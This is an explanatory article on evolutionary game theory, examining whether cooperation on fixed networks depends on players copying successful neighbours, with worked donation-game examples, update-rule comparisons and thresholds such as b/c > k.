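# Imitation and network reciprocity: does cooperation on networks depend on copying successful neighbours?

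## What is a game on a network, and what does an update rule do?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread in a population when the success of each behaviour depends on what others are doing. Biologists began to develop it in the 1970s from economists' game theory of rational players, and economists, physicists and sociologists now use it too. One of its main problems is explaining cooperation. Helpers give something up, so they should lose ground to individuals who take help and give none, yet people and many animals often help each other. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Robert May offered one possible answer with simulations in which cooperators survived when each player interacted only with a few fixed neighbours. This effect is called network reciprocity, meaning that cooperation does better on a sparse fixed network than in a well-mixed population, where everyone is equally likely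 to meet everyone else.

The name "network reciprocity" is a little misleading, because nobody in these models has to reciprocate. A cooperator helps every neighbour in every round, whatever they do, and a defector helps nobody. This simplicity is much of the attraction. Researchers have put network reciprocity forward as the simplest mechanism for cooperation, as Della Rossa, Dercole and Di Meglio note in *Direct Reciprocity and Model-Predictive Strategy Update Explain the Network Reciprocity* (2020).

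### The donation game

The usual test case is the donation game. A cooperator pays a cost c and the other player receives a benefit b, with b greater than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Two players who meet each make this choice, so there are four possible payoffs:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | b − c | −c |
| Defect | b | 0 |

With b = 5 and c = 1, the entries are 4 and −1 in the top row and 5 and 0 in the bottom row. Defecting yields one unit more in either column, but two cooperators (4 each) do better than two defectors (0 each). Any game with this tension is a prisoner's dilemma. The donation game is the simplest version because a single number, the benefit-to-cost ratio b/c, describes how favourable it is to cooperation. In *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), Nowak measures cost and benefit in units of fitness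 (reproductive success) and allows reproduction to be genetic or cultural. The same model can therefore describe genes spreading through offspring or habits spreading through copying, and much of the later difficulty comes from switching between these two interpretations.

In a well-mixed population defection wins. Suppose that i of the N players cooperate and that everyone meets everyone else equally often. Nowak's formulas for the average payoff per encounter are

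- b(i − 1)/(N − 1) − c for a cooperator,
- bi/(N − 1) for a defector.

The defector is ahead by c + b/(N − 1). The defector avoids the cost c, and the small extra term arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own help. With 101 players, 51 of them cooperators, and b = 5 and c = 1, cooperators average 1.5 and defectors 2.55. The gap of 1.05 stays the same however many cooperators there are, so there is no level at which their decline would stop. As selection replaces cooperators with defectors, the average payoff of the whole population, (b − c)i/N for i cooperators, falls at every step, from 4 when everyone cooperates to 0 when no one does.

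Theorists often study the same process in an infinite population with the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share grows in proportion to its lead over the average payoff. Any positive fraction of defectors then leads to full defection, as Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez show in their review *Evolutionary game theory* (2009). Unlike network models, the equation assumes that players meet at random or that each plays against all the others.

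### Players on a network

In a game on a network, each player occupies a node, and the links determine who plays with whom. A player's degree, k, is its number of neighbours. In each round, a player either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, and adds up the payoffs. A well-mixed population of N players is the special case in which every player is linked to every other with equal weight, so k = N − 1.

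A player on such a network takes a single action towards all its neighbours, so it cannot help three friendly neighbours while refusing a fourth who exploits it. In *How evolution affects network reciprocity in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Cimini and Sánchez built their model this way partly because recent experiments with human players had the same set-up.

Now fix what the neighbours do and ask what a player gains by switching from cooperation to defection. Say that m of the k neighbours cooperate. A cooperator receives b from each of those m and pays c to all k, which makes mb − kc. A defector receives the same mb and pays nothing. The difference is

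mb − (mb − kc) = kc.

The number m has dropped out, and nothing about the rest of the network ever entered. For k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1 the payoffs are:

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff if the player cooperates | −4 | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Payoff if the player defects | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
| Gain from defecting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The player gains 4 by defecting, while its neighbours lose 20 in total. It would gain by defecting however the cooperators were arranged, and a higher benefit b would not change the gain, since b cancels when its two payoffs are compared.

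In the donation game, a player's gain from defecting does not depend on m, the number of its k neighbours who cooperate. Many simulations instead set the payoff for mutual cooperation to 1 and for mutual defection to 0, and then vary T, what a defector gets from a cooperator, and S, what a cooperator gets from a defector. The gain from defecting is then m(T − 1) − (k − m)S, which can depend on m. Cimini and Sánchez report two cases. One, with T = 3/2 and S = −1/2, is a donation game with b = 3/2 and c = 1/2, so b/c = 3. The other has S = 0, the "weak" prisoner's dilemma, in which a player surrounded by defectors loses nothing by cooperating. Results for the weak game are therefore poor evidence about the donation game, and they often show more cooperation.

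The kc identity compares two actions open to one player in one neighbourhood, not the payoffs of two players. In the table, a cooperator with three cooperating neighbours earns 11, and a defector with only one earns 5. If these two are neighbours, the defector sees a cooperator earning more than twice as much, even though the cooperator would earn 15 by defecting and the defector would earn 1 by cooperating. In a well-mixed population, comparing actions and comparing players give nearly the same result, because everyone faces the same mix of others. On a sparse network the two comparisons can favour opposite actions, so it matters which one players act on.

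### Update rules

An update rule determines whether and how a player changes strategy between rounds. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in structured populations* (2018) defines it as specifying what information players use and how they turn it into a decision. Szabó and Fáth, in *Evolutionary games on graphs* (2007), call update rules "meta-strategies", or strategies about strategies, and stress that no law of nature dictates them, so modellers have to choose them. Usually every player in a model follows the same rule and responds to the present state of the neighbourhood without looking ahead.

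These are the ones that matter most here:

| Update rule | What the updating player does | What it must know | Uses neighbours' payoffs | Can bring back a lost strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate-the-best | Adopts the strategy that earned most among its neighbours and itself | All neighbours' strategies and payoffs, own payoff | Yes | No |
| Death-birth | Drops its strategy and takes over a neighbour's, with chances proportional to the neighbours' fitness | All neighbours' strategies and payoffs | Yes | No |
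| Pairwise comparison | Picks one neighbour at random and is more likely to copy it the more it out-earns the player | One neighbour's strategy and payoff, own payoff | Yes | No |
| Voter model | Copies a random neighbour | One neighbour's strategy | No | No |
| Best response | Chooses the action that would pay most if the neighbours repeated their last actions | Neighbours' last actions, the payoff table | No | Yes |
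| Aspiration-based learning | Tends to repeat an action that paid well enough and to abandon one that did not | Own action and payoff, own aspiration level | No | Yes |

An example shows how much these rules differ. Suppose a player with four neighbours cooperates, with b = 5 and c = 1, and earns 6. Two of the neighbours cooperate, earning 11 and 1, and the other two defect, earning 10 and 5.

Under imitate-the-best, the player keeps cooperating because the top earner is a cooperator. Under best response, it defects, since that would earn it 10 instead of 6. Under the voter model, it cooperates or defects with equal probability. An aspiration-based learner would be satisfied if its aspiration level were 5 and dissatisfied if it were 8, regardless of what its neighbours earned.

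Death-birth updating needs a way to turn payoff into fitness. In *Evolutionary dynamics in structured populations* (2010), Nowak, Tarnita and Antal use fitness = 1 + w × payoff, where w, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoff affects fitness. With w = 0.1, the two cooperating neighbours have fitness 2.1 and 1.1 and the two defecting neighbours have 2.0 and 1.5, so a cooperator fills the empty site with probability 3.2/6.7, or about 48%. In biological terms, a player dies and its neighbours compete for the site. Nowak, Tarnita and Antal also give a social interpretation, in which a player decides to reconsider and picks a neighbour to learn from.

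A common choice for pairwise comparison is the Fermi rule, in which a player copies the chosen neighbour with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β × lead)). The lead is the neighbour's payoff minus the player's own, and β sets how sharply players respond to it. With β = 0.1, the player copies the defector who earns 10 with probability 0.60 and the defector who earns 5 with probability 0.48. The player picks each neighbour for comparison with probability 1/4, so it defects with probability about 0.27. Under both this rule and death-birth, a player can copy a neighbour who earns less.

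Papers name update rules inconsistently. In Nowak and colleagues' version of death-birth, the updating player's own payoff does not affect the outcome. Cimini and Sánchez, and Roca and colleagues, use "death-birth" for a rule in which the player also competes for its own place, which other authors call "imitation" updating. *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* (2023) treats the variants as one family, defined by how many neighbours a player sees and how much weight it gives its own information. In death-birth, a player sees all its neighbours and gives itself no weight. In imitation updating, it sees all its neighbours and counts itself as one more. In pairwise comparison, it sees one neighbour and gives itself half the weight. If it sees one neighbour and gives itself no weight, it has nothing to compare, so payoffs have no effect.

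The last two columns of the table mark two separate distinctions. A rule is imitative if a player can only adopt a strategy that a neighbour already uses, and innovative if it can bring back a strategy that no neighbour uses. In a finite population, an imitative rule can never leave a state in which everyone has the same strategy. The other distinction is payoff comparison, which means that players use their neighbours' payoffs to decide whether, or whom, to copy. The voter model is purely imitative but ignores payoffs. Nowak and colleagues let a player copy a successful teacher with probability 1 − u and pick a strategy at random with probability u, so their rule uses payoffs but is, strictly, innovative. Aspiration rules can be imitative or innovative, since a dissatisfied player might copy a neighbour or try something of its own. Whether cooperation depends on imitation is therefore two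 questions, one about copying neighbours and one about comparing payoffs. Cimini and Sánchez emphasise payoff comparison.

The choice of update rule often makes no difference to the outcome in a well-mixed population, according to Roca and colleagues, but it is crucial on a network.

### What it means for cooperation to succeed

Authors who report that cooperation "succeeds", "evolves" or "is favoured" can mean at least three things.

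- Invasion: a few cooperators, appearing where almost everyone defects, increase in number.
- Persistence: a population that begins with plenty of cooperators still has some after a long time.
- Fixation: cooperators take over entirely.

None of these guarantees the others. Simulations mostly measure persistence. Roca and colleagues typically run 10,000 players for 10,000 time steps and average the share of cooperators over the last 1,000. Cimini and Sánchez start with about half of all actions cooperative, so some cooperators are grouped together by chance. A lone cooperator has only defectors as neighbours. With k = 4 it earns −4 while each of those defectors earns at least 5, and under imitate-the-best it disappears after one update. Persistence can also be temporary. Under an imitative rule with some randomness, such as death-birth, a finite population can reach a uniform state and then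 never leave it, but the waiting time grows so fast with population size, as Szabó and Fáth point out, that a mixed population can outlast any simulation. Imitate-the-best is deterministic, and under it a mixture of cooperators and defectors can stay fixed or repeat the same few patterns forever.

Mathematical work mostly concerns the fixation probability of cooperation, which is the chance that one cooperator, placed at random among defectors, ends up converting the whole population. The benchmark is the case where payoffs have no influence on who copies whom. Under an imitative rule, the strategy of exactly one of the N original players then eventually takes over, so their N chances add up to 1 and average 1/N. On an irregular network some positions give a better chance than others, so *Public goods games on any population structure* defines the fixation probability as an average over all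 starting positions. By the usual convention, selection "favours" cooperation if the fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

This is a modest standard, since in a population of 1,000 a cooperator with a fixation probability of 0.0011 counts as favoured even though it dies out 99.89% of the time. A lone cooperator among defectors and a lone defector among cooperators can also both have fixation probabilities above 1/N, or both below it. *Multiplayer social dilemmas in completely mixed populations and networks of mixing communities* therefore uses the phrase only when the cooperator's probability is above 1/N and the defector's is below it.

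Exact fixation probabilities are hard to compute on a network, so theorists usually assume weak selection, the limit in which game payoffs have only a small effect on who is copied. In Nowak and colleagues' formula, this means letting w go to zero. In the worked position above, setting w = 0.001 raises the chance that a cooperator fills the place from 48% to 49.96%. The fixation probability is then 1/N plus a small correction proportional to the intensity of selection, as in *Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates*, and one only has to find the sign of the correction. The field's best-known result, that cooperation succeeds if b/c exceeds k, was derived in this limit. However, Roca and colleagues found that results under weak and strong selection are not comparable, and that weakening selection removes much of the network's influence.

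The set-up is still in common use. *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations* (2026) combines the donation game, death-birth updating, weak selection and fixation probabilities, and *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (2026) assumes that individuals imitate successful role models. Critics object to that assumption. The disputed claim is that unconditional cooperators can do better on a sparse fixed network than in a well-mixed population because players copy neighbours who earn more, even though each cooperator would earn kc more by defecting, and that this advantage largely disappears if players instead respond to their own payoffs.

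## How does copying successful neighbours let unconditional cooperators survive?

In 1992 Nowak and May put one player on every cell of a large square grid. In each round, every player played a prisoner's dilemma with its neighbours, usually the players in the eight surrounding cells. They used the weak prisoner's dilemma, in which two cooperators earn 1 each and only T, a defector's payoff from a cooperator, varies. After each round all players applied imitate-the-best simultaneously, so the only randomness was in the starting arrangement.

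Nowak and Sigmund (1999), in *Games on Grids*, use a grid whose left half cooperates and whose right half defects to explain how cooperators spread. A cooperator at the border has five cooperating neighbours and earns 5. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3T. If T is below 5/3, the defector copies the more successful cooperator, and the border moves one column to the right every round. Defectors do well only next to cooperators, so when their neighbours copy them, their payoffs fall.

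Nowak and May found that for many values of T, and from most starting arrangements, cooperators and defectors coexisted indefinitely, sometimes in frozen patterns and sometimes in chaotic ones. In their best-known result, for T between 1.8 and 2.0, the share of cooperators settled at about 32% from many different starts. In that version each player also played against itself. Self-play raises the border cooperator's score from 5 to 6 and gives the defector nothing, so cooperators keep advancing along a straight border until T reaches 2. Nowak and Sigmund consider the main results independent of such details. That is fair for coexistence in general, but the range of T that allows it does depend on self-play. When Segovia-Martin (2026), in *Topological traps in evolutionary games*, ran the model without self-play, an average of about 0.005% of players were still cooperating at T = 1.8 after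 100 rounds.

In 1993, Huberman and Glance objected that simultaneous updating needs a clock shared by the whole population. When they updated one randomly chosen player at a time, defectors took over completely. Nowak and his co-authors replied that this happened only in part of the parameter range, and that elsewhere cooperators persisted under both kinds of timing. They also varied how strictly players copied the top scorer. When players copied in proportion to score, cooperators survived only for a rather small range of T, although one-at-a-time updating then helped them slightly. The high cooperation levels in the original model therefore depend a good deal on players strictly copying the top scorer.

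### A block of four cooperators

In the donation game, unlike the weak game, cooperators in a cluster have to earn back the c that each pays per neighbour. On a grid where each player has four neighbours, each cooperator in a two-by-two block surrounded by defectors has two cooperating neighbours and earns 2b − 4c. Each defector along the edge of the block has one cooperating neighbour and earns b. The cooperators earn more than these defectors if 2b − 4c > b, which means b/c > 4.

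With b = 5 and c = 1 the payoffs are as follows, with the cooperators in bold:

| | | | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 5 | **6** | **6** | 5 |
| 5 | **6** | **6** | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Under imitate-the-best, all eight edge defectors switch to cooperation, because each has a cooperating neighbour that earns 6 and no other neighbour that earns more than 5. The block grows from 4 cooperators to 12, then 20, then 32. With b = 3, the cooperators earn 2 and the edge defectors earn 3, so the block disappears in one round.

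Each of the four would still earn 4c more by defecting. The cluster grows because the players at its edge compare their neighbours' payoffs with their own.

The threshold of 4 is specific to this shape. Along a straight border on the same grid, a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and earns 3b − 4c, while the defector opposite earns b, so cooperators advance if b/c > 2. A general threshold has to average over all the shapes that clusters take as they grow, break up and merge.

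### Why the threshold is the number of neighbours

Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks*, found that under death-birth updating, in which neighbours compete for a vacated place, selection favours cooperation if b/c > k.

The simplest case is a ring, where everyone has two neighbours. One cooperator's descendants always form a single unbroken stretch, and its length changes only when a player at one of its two ends drops out.

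- If the defector just outside the end drops out, the rivals for its place are the last cooperator, earning b − 2c, and the next defector along, earning 0.
- If the last cooperator drops out, the rivals are the cooperator behind it, earning 2b − 2c, and the defector just outside, earning b.

The cooperating rival leads by b − 2c in both cases, so the stretch tends to grow if b/c > 2. The last cooperator and the defector beside it never compete here. If they did, the defector would always have the higher payoff, b against b − 2c. Under death-birth updating, the competing players are two steps apart, and a cooperator two steps from a defector has more cooperators around it than the defector does. Some other copying rules never favour cooperators because they make adjacent players compete.

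When each player has three or more neighbours, a cluster can break into pieces of any shape, which makes direct calculation impractical. Ohtsuki and colleagues therefore used pair approximation, which tracks only the overall share of cooperators, p, and how often linked players match. It describes the matching with q(C|C), the chance that a cooperator's neighbour cooperates, and q(C|D), the chance that a defector's neighbour does. Otherwise, it treats a player's neighbours as independent of one another.

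When selection is weak, copying is almost random and p changes very slowly. The matching adjusts much faster, so for any p it settles at the level where links between two cooperators form as fast as they disappear.

1. A defector drops out and a cooperator fills the place. The new cooperator now has a link to the neighbour it copied, which certainly cooperates. Each of its other k − 1 neighbours cooperates with probability q(C|D). The gain is 1 + (k − 1)q(C|D) links.
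2. A cooperator drops out and a defector fills the place. The neighbour it copied defects, so no link between cooperators was there to lose. Each of the other k − 1 neighbours cooperated with probability q(C|C). The loss is (k − 1)q(C|C) links.

Under random copying the two events happen equally often, so gain and loss balance when

(k − 1)q(C|C) − (k − 1)q(C|D) = 1.

A cooperator has, on average, exactly one more cooperator among its other k − 1 neighbours than a defector has. This difference arises because a player who copies a neighbour ends up next to at least one player with the same strategy. This step does not depend on payoffs, and the voter model produces the same clustering.

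Now let a cooperator and a defector compete for a vacancy. The player who left gave both of them the same amount, so only their other k − 1 neighbours matter for what they receive. The cooperator earns b(k − 1)q(C|C) − kc and the defector earns b(k − 1)q(C|D). The difference is b − kc. For k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1, the formulas give:

| Share of cooperators in the population | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
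| Cooperators among a cooperator's other 3 neighbours | 1.2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Cooperators among a defector's other 3 neighbours | 0.2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Cooperator's payoff | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Defector's payoff | 1 | 5 | 9 |

A cooperator helps all k of its neighbours and, because cooperators cluster, receives one more act of help than a defector does. Without clustering, it would lose this extra help and trail the defector by kc, as it does in a well-mixed population. With more neighbours, a cooperator gives more help but still receives only one extra act, so cooperators do better on sparse networks.

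The lead stays the same as cooperators spread. In the calculation by Ohtsuki and colleagues, the expected change in p at each update (for k of at least 3) works out in the donation game as

w(k − 2)/((k − 1)N) × p(1 − p)(b − kc),

where w is the intensity of selection. The sign depends only on b − kc, so above the threshold cooperators tend to gain whether they are rare or common, and below it they tend to lose. Ohtsuki and colleagues compare their rule with Hamilton's rule from biology, under which natural selection can favour helping relatives if b/c exceeds 1/r, where r measures how closely related they are. The fraction 1/k has the place of r.

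### From approximation to theorem

Pair approximation is exact only on an infinite tree, a network with no loops. Large random regular networks, where everyone has k randomly chosen neighbours, are close to such a tree because their loops are long. *Evolutionary games on graphs* reports that the method is less reliable on grids, which have many short loops.

Chen (2011), in *Sharp benefit-to-cost rules for the evolution of cooperation on regular graphs*, removed the doubt with a proof that uses no pair approximation. It covers every finite connected network on which all players have the same degree. For one cooperator in a random position, the fixation probability under weak selection is

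1/N + (w/2N) × [(N − 2)(b − kc) − 2(k − 1)b],

plus terms of order w², which are negligible when w is small enough. When N is large this is close to 1/N + w(b − kc)/2. So for a fixed k and any b/c above k, cooperation is favoured on every sufficiently large regular network. Chen's result also holds for any starting number of cooperators placed at random: n of them take over with probability above n/N. On a complete network, where k = N − 1, the correction is negative for any positive b and c once there are three or more players.

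Allen and Nowak (2014), in *Games on graphs*, give another derivation that helps explain why loops matter so little. Their method is to trace ancestry. Two players may match because their strategies go back, copy by copy, to the same original player, and how likely that is depends on how far apart they are. If one moves from n random steps away to n + 1, this likelihood drops by an amount proportional to N × r(n) − 1, where r(n) is the chance that a random walk of n steps along the links ends where it started. (A negative value means a rise.)

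Under death-birth updating a cooperator has to out-earn, on average, the players two steps away. It is more likely to pay the cost than they are, by the total drop between distances 0 and 2, which is proportional to N − 2. It also has more cooperating neighbours than they have, by the drop between distances 1 and 3, proportional to N/k − 2. The k enters because a random walk returns after two steps with probability 1/k: your neighbour picks one of its k neighbours, and one of those is you. Cooperation does better than defection if b(N/k − 2) > c(N − 2), or

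b/c > (N − 2)/(N/k − 2).

Triangles of mutual neighbours affect only walks of three steps or more, which do not appear in the condition. *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (2026), a recent review, lists the absence of triangles, an infinite population and equal degrees among the assumptions behind the analytical conditions for regular networks. Chen's theorem removes the need for the assumption about triangles in the donation game under death-birth updating.

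### How large the advantage is

The theorem holds in the limit of weak selection, and the advantage it guarantees can be tiny. Suppose there are 1,000 players, with k = 4, b = 5, c = 1 and w = 0.0001. In the fitness formula of Ohtsuki and colleagues, 1 − w + w × payoff, a player who earns 6 has fitness 1.0005 and one who earns 5 has fitness 1.0004. Chen's formula then gives a lone cooperator a fixation probability of about 0.00105 and a lone defector among cooperators about 0.00095, compared with 0.001 if payoffs had no effect.

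A larger w gives a larger advantage, but the terms neglected in the formula then start to matter. According to *Wright-Fisher diffusions for evolutionary games with death-birth updating* (2017), biologists usually take weak selection to mean that w is at most of the order of 1/N. In larger populations, payoffs must therefore have less influence on copying for the formula to apply. The result is good evidence about the direction of selection, but much weaker evidence that a population will end up cooperating when people respond strongly to payoffs.

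An effect this small takes many simulation runs to detect. Ohtsuki and colleagues simulated populations of 100 and 500 players on rings, grids, random regular networks, random networks and scale-free networks, in which a few players have very many neighbours. Average degrees ranged from 2 to 10, and w was 0.01. They estimated each fixation probability from a million runs. With 100 players, that is enough to measure a probability near 0.01 to within about 0.0001.

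The simulations agreed well with the rule, with deviations all in one direction. Cooperators needed a ratio somewhat above k, and the shortfall was smaller with 500 players than with 100. The condition for finite populations accounts for this on regular networks:

| Degree k | Threshold in a very large population | With 500 players | With 100 players |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.01 | 2.04 |
| 4 | 4 | 4.05 | 4.26 |
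| 8 | 8 | 8.23 | 9.33 |
| 10 | 10 | 10.38 | 12.25 |

Once each player has links to half the population or more, no benefit-to-cost ratio is high enough for selection to favour cooperation. For networks where players have different numbers of links, Ohtsuki and colleagues had simulations but no derivation. In those simulations, the average degree worked roughly as k, though the fit was slightly worse on scale-free networks.

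The threshold for invasion can differ from the one for fixation. Ohtsuki and colleagues cite an earlier model by van Baalen and Rand that included empty sites and required b/c > k²/(k − 1) for invasion, or b/c > 5.33 when k = 4.

### Which clusters survive under imitate-the-best

Under weak selection a grid and a random regular network with the same N and k have the same threshold. Under imitate-the-best they behave very differently. Segovia-Martin compared a 100 × 100 grid with a random regular network of 10,000 players, both with k = 8. Half the players cooperated at the start, payoffs were those of the weak game without self-play, and each setting had 1,000 runs of 100 rounds. The average share of cooperators at the end was:

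| T | Grid | Random regular network |
|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 94% | 92% |
| 1.20 | 90% | 50% |
| 1.40 | 82% | 21% |
| 1.55 | 88% | 0.3% |
| 1.60 | 43% | 0.2% |
| 1.65 | 21% | 0.3% |
| 1.70 | 0.02% | 0.4% |
| 1.80 | 0.005% | 0.4% |

The grid figures for 1.60 and 1.65 are snapshots, since many clusters were still growing slowly when the runs stopped.

On the grid, when T was above 5/3, every surviving cluster of cooperators was a filled rectangle at least three cells on each side. In a three-by-three block, the centre earns 8, the middle cooperator on each side earns 5 and the corners earn 3. The best-placed defector outside touches three cooperators and earns 3T. When 3T is below 5, the block grows. When 3T is between 5 and 8, that defector earns more than every cooperator at the edge, but the block stays the same because all eight edge cooperators are also neighbours of the centre, which earns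 more than the defector.

A random regular network has almost no such blocks, because two neighbours of the same player are hardly ever neighbours of each other. Clusters there can survive as stars, in which a cooperating hub has eight neighbours who all cooperate. The hub earns 8, and each of the eight keeps copying it. Single stars and pairs of joined stars made up about nine in ten of the surviving clusters at T = 1.8. Both the blocks and the stars contain a player whose neighbours all cooperate. Segovia-Martin conjectures that the most common survivors at high T on regular networks of other degrees also contain such a player.

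The same arithmetic works in the donation game. With k = 8, a three-by-three block of cooperators persists if the centre's payoff, 8b − 8c, exceeds the 3b earned by the best-placed defector, which means b/c > 1.6. The block grows if b/c > 4. A star persists if 8b − 8c > b, or b/c > 8/7. The two thresholds for persistence are far below k = 8, but they concern the survival of nine cooperators, whereas the rule b/c > k concerns the chance of converting everyone.

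In a star of cooperators with b = 2 and c = 1, the hub earns 8. Each of its neighbours receives 2 from the hub but loses 1 for each of the eight players it helps, so it earns −6. The defectors next to it earn 2, and it would also earn 2 if it defected. It keeps cooperating because it copies the highest-earning player it can see, which is the hub.

Blocks and stars are rare because they have to form before defectors overrun them. With half the players cooperating at random, about 20 of the 10,000 start as cooperators with eight cooperating neighbours, on either network. At T = 1.8 the random network ended with fewer than three surviving clusters per run on average, and the grid ended with one cluster in every twenty runs. Segovia-Martin attributes much of the loss to stray cooperators nearby, which raise the payoffs of the defectors they touch. A hub with three cooperating neighbours earns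 3 and can convert a defecting neighbour that has no other cooperator beside it, since that defector earns only 1.8. If the defector also touches one stray cooperator, it earns 3.6 and keeps defecting, and the hub may copy it.

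## Does every kind of copying help cooperators?

The rule b/c > k applies to death-birth updating. Other copying rules have different thresholds, and two widely used ones never favour cooperators, however large the benefit. Ohtsuki and Nowak (2006) derived these results in *The Replicator Equation on Graphs* for four rules under weak selection, on very large networks where every player has the same degree k (at least 3). Besides death-birth and pairwise comparison, they studied imitation updating, in which the player also competes for its own place, and birth-death updating. In birth-death updating, all players compete to reproduce, with chances proportional to fitness, and the winner's offspring replaces a random neighbour of the winner.

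In the donation game their results are:

| Update rule | The share of cooperators changes with the sign of | Selection favours cooperation if |
|---|---|---|
| Death-birth | b − kc | b/c > k |
| Imitation | b − (k + 2)c | b/c > k + 2 |
| Birth-death | −c | never |
| Pairwise comparison | −c | never |

With k = 4 and b/c = 5, cooperators tend to gain under death-birth updating and to lose under the other three rules.

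### Competing with the player next door

All four rules produce the same clustering under weak selection, with one more cooperator among a cooperator's other k − 1 neighbours than among a defector's. The rules differ in which individuals compete with each other.

Under pairwise comparison, a strategy can change only when a player compares itself with a neighbour who behaves differently. A cooperator therefore competes with a defector right beside it. Using q(C|C) and q(C|D) as before for the chance that a neighbour of a cooperator or of a defector cooperates, their average payoffs are

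- b(k − 1)q(C|C) − kc for the cooperator,
- b + b(k − 1)q(C|D) for the defector.

The extra b in the defector's payoff comes from the cooperator it is competing with. The cooperator's lead is

b × [(k − 1)q(C|C) − (k − 1)q(C|D) − 1] − kc = b × (1 − 1) − kc = −kc.

Clustering gives the cooperator one extra act of help, and the defector gets one extra act of help from the cooperator. The two cancel, and the cooperator is behind by the full cost of helping its k neighbours. For k = 4, b = 5 and c = 1:

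| Share of cooperators in the population | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator's payoff | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Payoff of a defector two steps away | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Payoff of a defector next door | 6 | 10 | 14 |

Raising b does not help cooperators. With b = 1,000 and half the population cooperating, the cooperator earns 1,996 and the neighbouring defector earns 2,000.

Birth-death updating gives the same result, because adjacent players again compete with each other. Where a cooperator and a defector are neighbours, the cooperator's offspring replaces the defector at a rate proportional to the cooperator's fitness, and the defector's offspring replaces the cooperator at a rate proportional to the defector's fitness.

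Imitation updating mixes both kinds of contest. The player who reconsiders competes with each of its k neighbours, and the neighbours also compete among themselves, in k(k − 1)/2 pairs. Only a contest between a cooperator and a defector matters. Because of the clustering, two neighbours of the same player differ in strategy k/(k − 1) times as often as two adjacent players do, so for every contest that matters between adjacent players there are k/2 between players two steps apart. The cooperator trails by kc next door and leads by b − kc at two steps. Cooperators gain overall if

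(k/2)(b − kc) − kc > 0,

which simplifies to b/c > k + 2.

Some later papers blur these differences. *Rethinking network reciprocity over social ties* (Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi, 2018) associates the rule b/c > k with "an imitation-like evolutionary process" and lists pairwise comparison among the processes under which network reciprocity works. Pairwise comparison can sustain cooperation in some simulations with stronger selection, but it never favours cooperators in the setting where the b/c > k rule holds.

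### Giving weight to one's own payoff

The 2023 model of imitation with incomplete information makes the transition between these rules gradual. Let s be the number of neighbours a player consults and θ the weight, between 0 and 1, that it gives its own information. In a large population, selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k + 2(k − 1) × θ/(1 − θ) × s/(s − 1).

If θ = 0, the second term disappears and the threshold is k for any s of at least 2. A player who ignores its own payoff and compares just two neighbours is as good for cooperators as one who compares all of them. If the player counts itself as one more neighbour, so that θ = 1/(s + 1), the number of neighbours it consults starts to matter. For k = 6 the thresholds are:

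| Neighbours consulted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff ignored | payoffs have no effect | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Own payoff counted as one more neighbour's | never | 16 | 11 | 9.3 | 8.5 | 8 |

So cooperators do worse when players have many neighbours but better when players consult many of them, again because of the distance between competitors. A player's neighbours are its first-order neighbours, and their other neighbours are its second-order neighbours. When an updating player takes its own payoff into account, it competes with its first-order neighbours, and the cooperator loses. When it compares two or more of its neighbours, the competitors are second-order neighbours of each other, and the cooperator wins if b/c > k. Increasing θ gives more weight to the competition between first-order neighbours. As θ approaches 1, the network stops helping cooperators,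 and the condition becomes the one for a well-mixed population.

In simulations where players consulted three neighbours on average, variation in how many each consulted made fixation of cooperation harder if players took their own payoffs into account. This fits the thresholds in the table, where going from three neighbours to two raises the threshold by 5, but going from three to four lowers it by only 1.7. The harm from players who consult fewer neighbours therefore outweighs the benefit from those who consult more. The variation made no difference if players ignored their own payoffs.

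On a regular network of any size N, the critical ratio for pairwise comparison is 1 − N, which is negative. Selection would favour paying the cost c only if doing so harmed the neighbour by more than (N − 1)c.

### Copying in groups

Much cooperation takes place in groups, and there the distance between competitors takes a new form. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* covers populations in which each player belongs to k groups of m members. An updating player picks s of its groups, looks at q members in each, and copies one of them with a chance proportional to fitness. Under weak selection the effect of the update rule depends on a single number, which its authors call information diversity. It is the probability that two of the consulted players come from different groups:

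D = (sq − q)/(sq − 1).

Their simplest example is the linear public goods game. Each cooperator pays c into a pot, the game multiplies the pot by a factor r, and all m members share it equally. If r is below m, a contributor gets back less than it paid, so defecting pays. For k = 6 and m = 4 their formula gives these thresholds for r:

| Players consulted | D | Cooperation needs r above |
|---|---|---|
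| One in each of two groups | 1 | 3.37 |
| Two in each of three groups | 0.8 | 3.47 |
| Two in each of two groups | 0.67 | 3.55 |
| Two or three, all in one group | 0 | 4 |

The last row is the counterpart of pairwise comparison. When D is 0, the threshold equals m for any group size, and at r = m a contributor gets back what it puts in. Copying within one group therefore never favours cooperators as long as there is a dilemma. The members share the same pot, so a defector benefits from the contribution of the cooperator it competes with.

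Here too, cooperation is harder when players also consider their own payoff. If a player consults one member of each of two groups, counting themselves as a third raises the threshold from 3.37 to 3.76. If all groups have two members, the model becomes an ordinary network. Any two neighbours then come from different groups, and D is 1 whenever s is at least 2, so the number of neighbours consulted made no difference in the first row of the earlier table.

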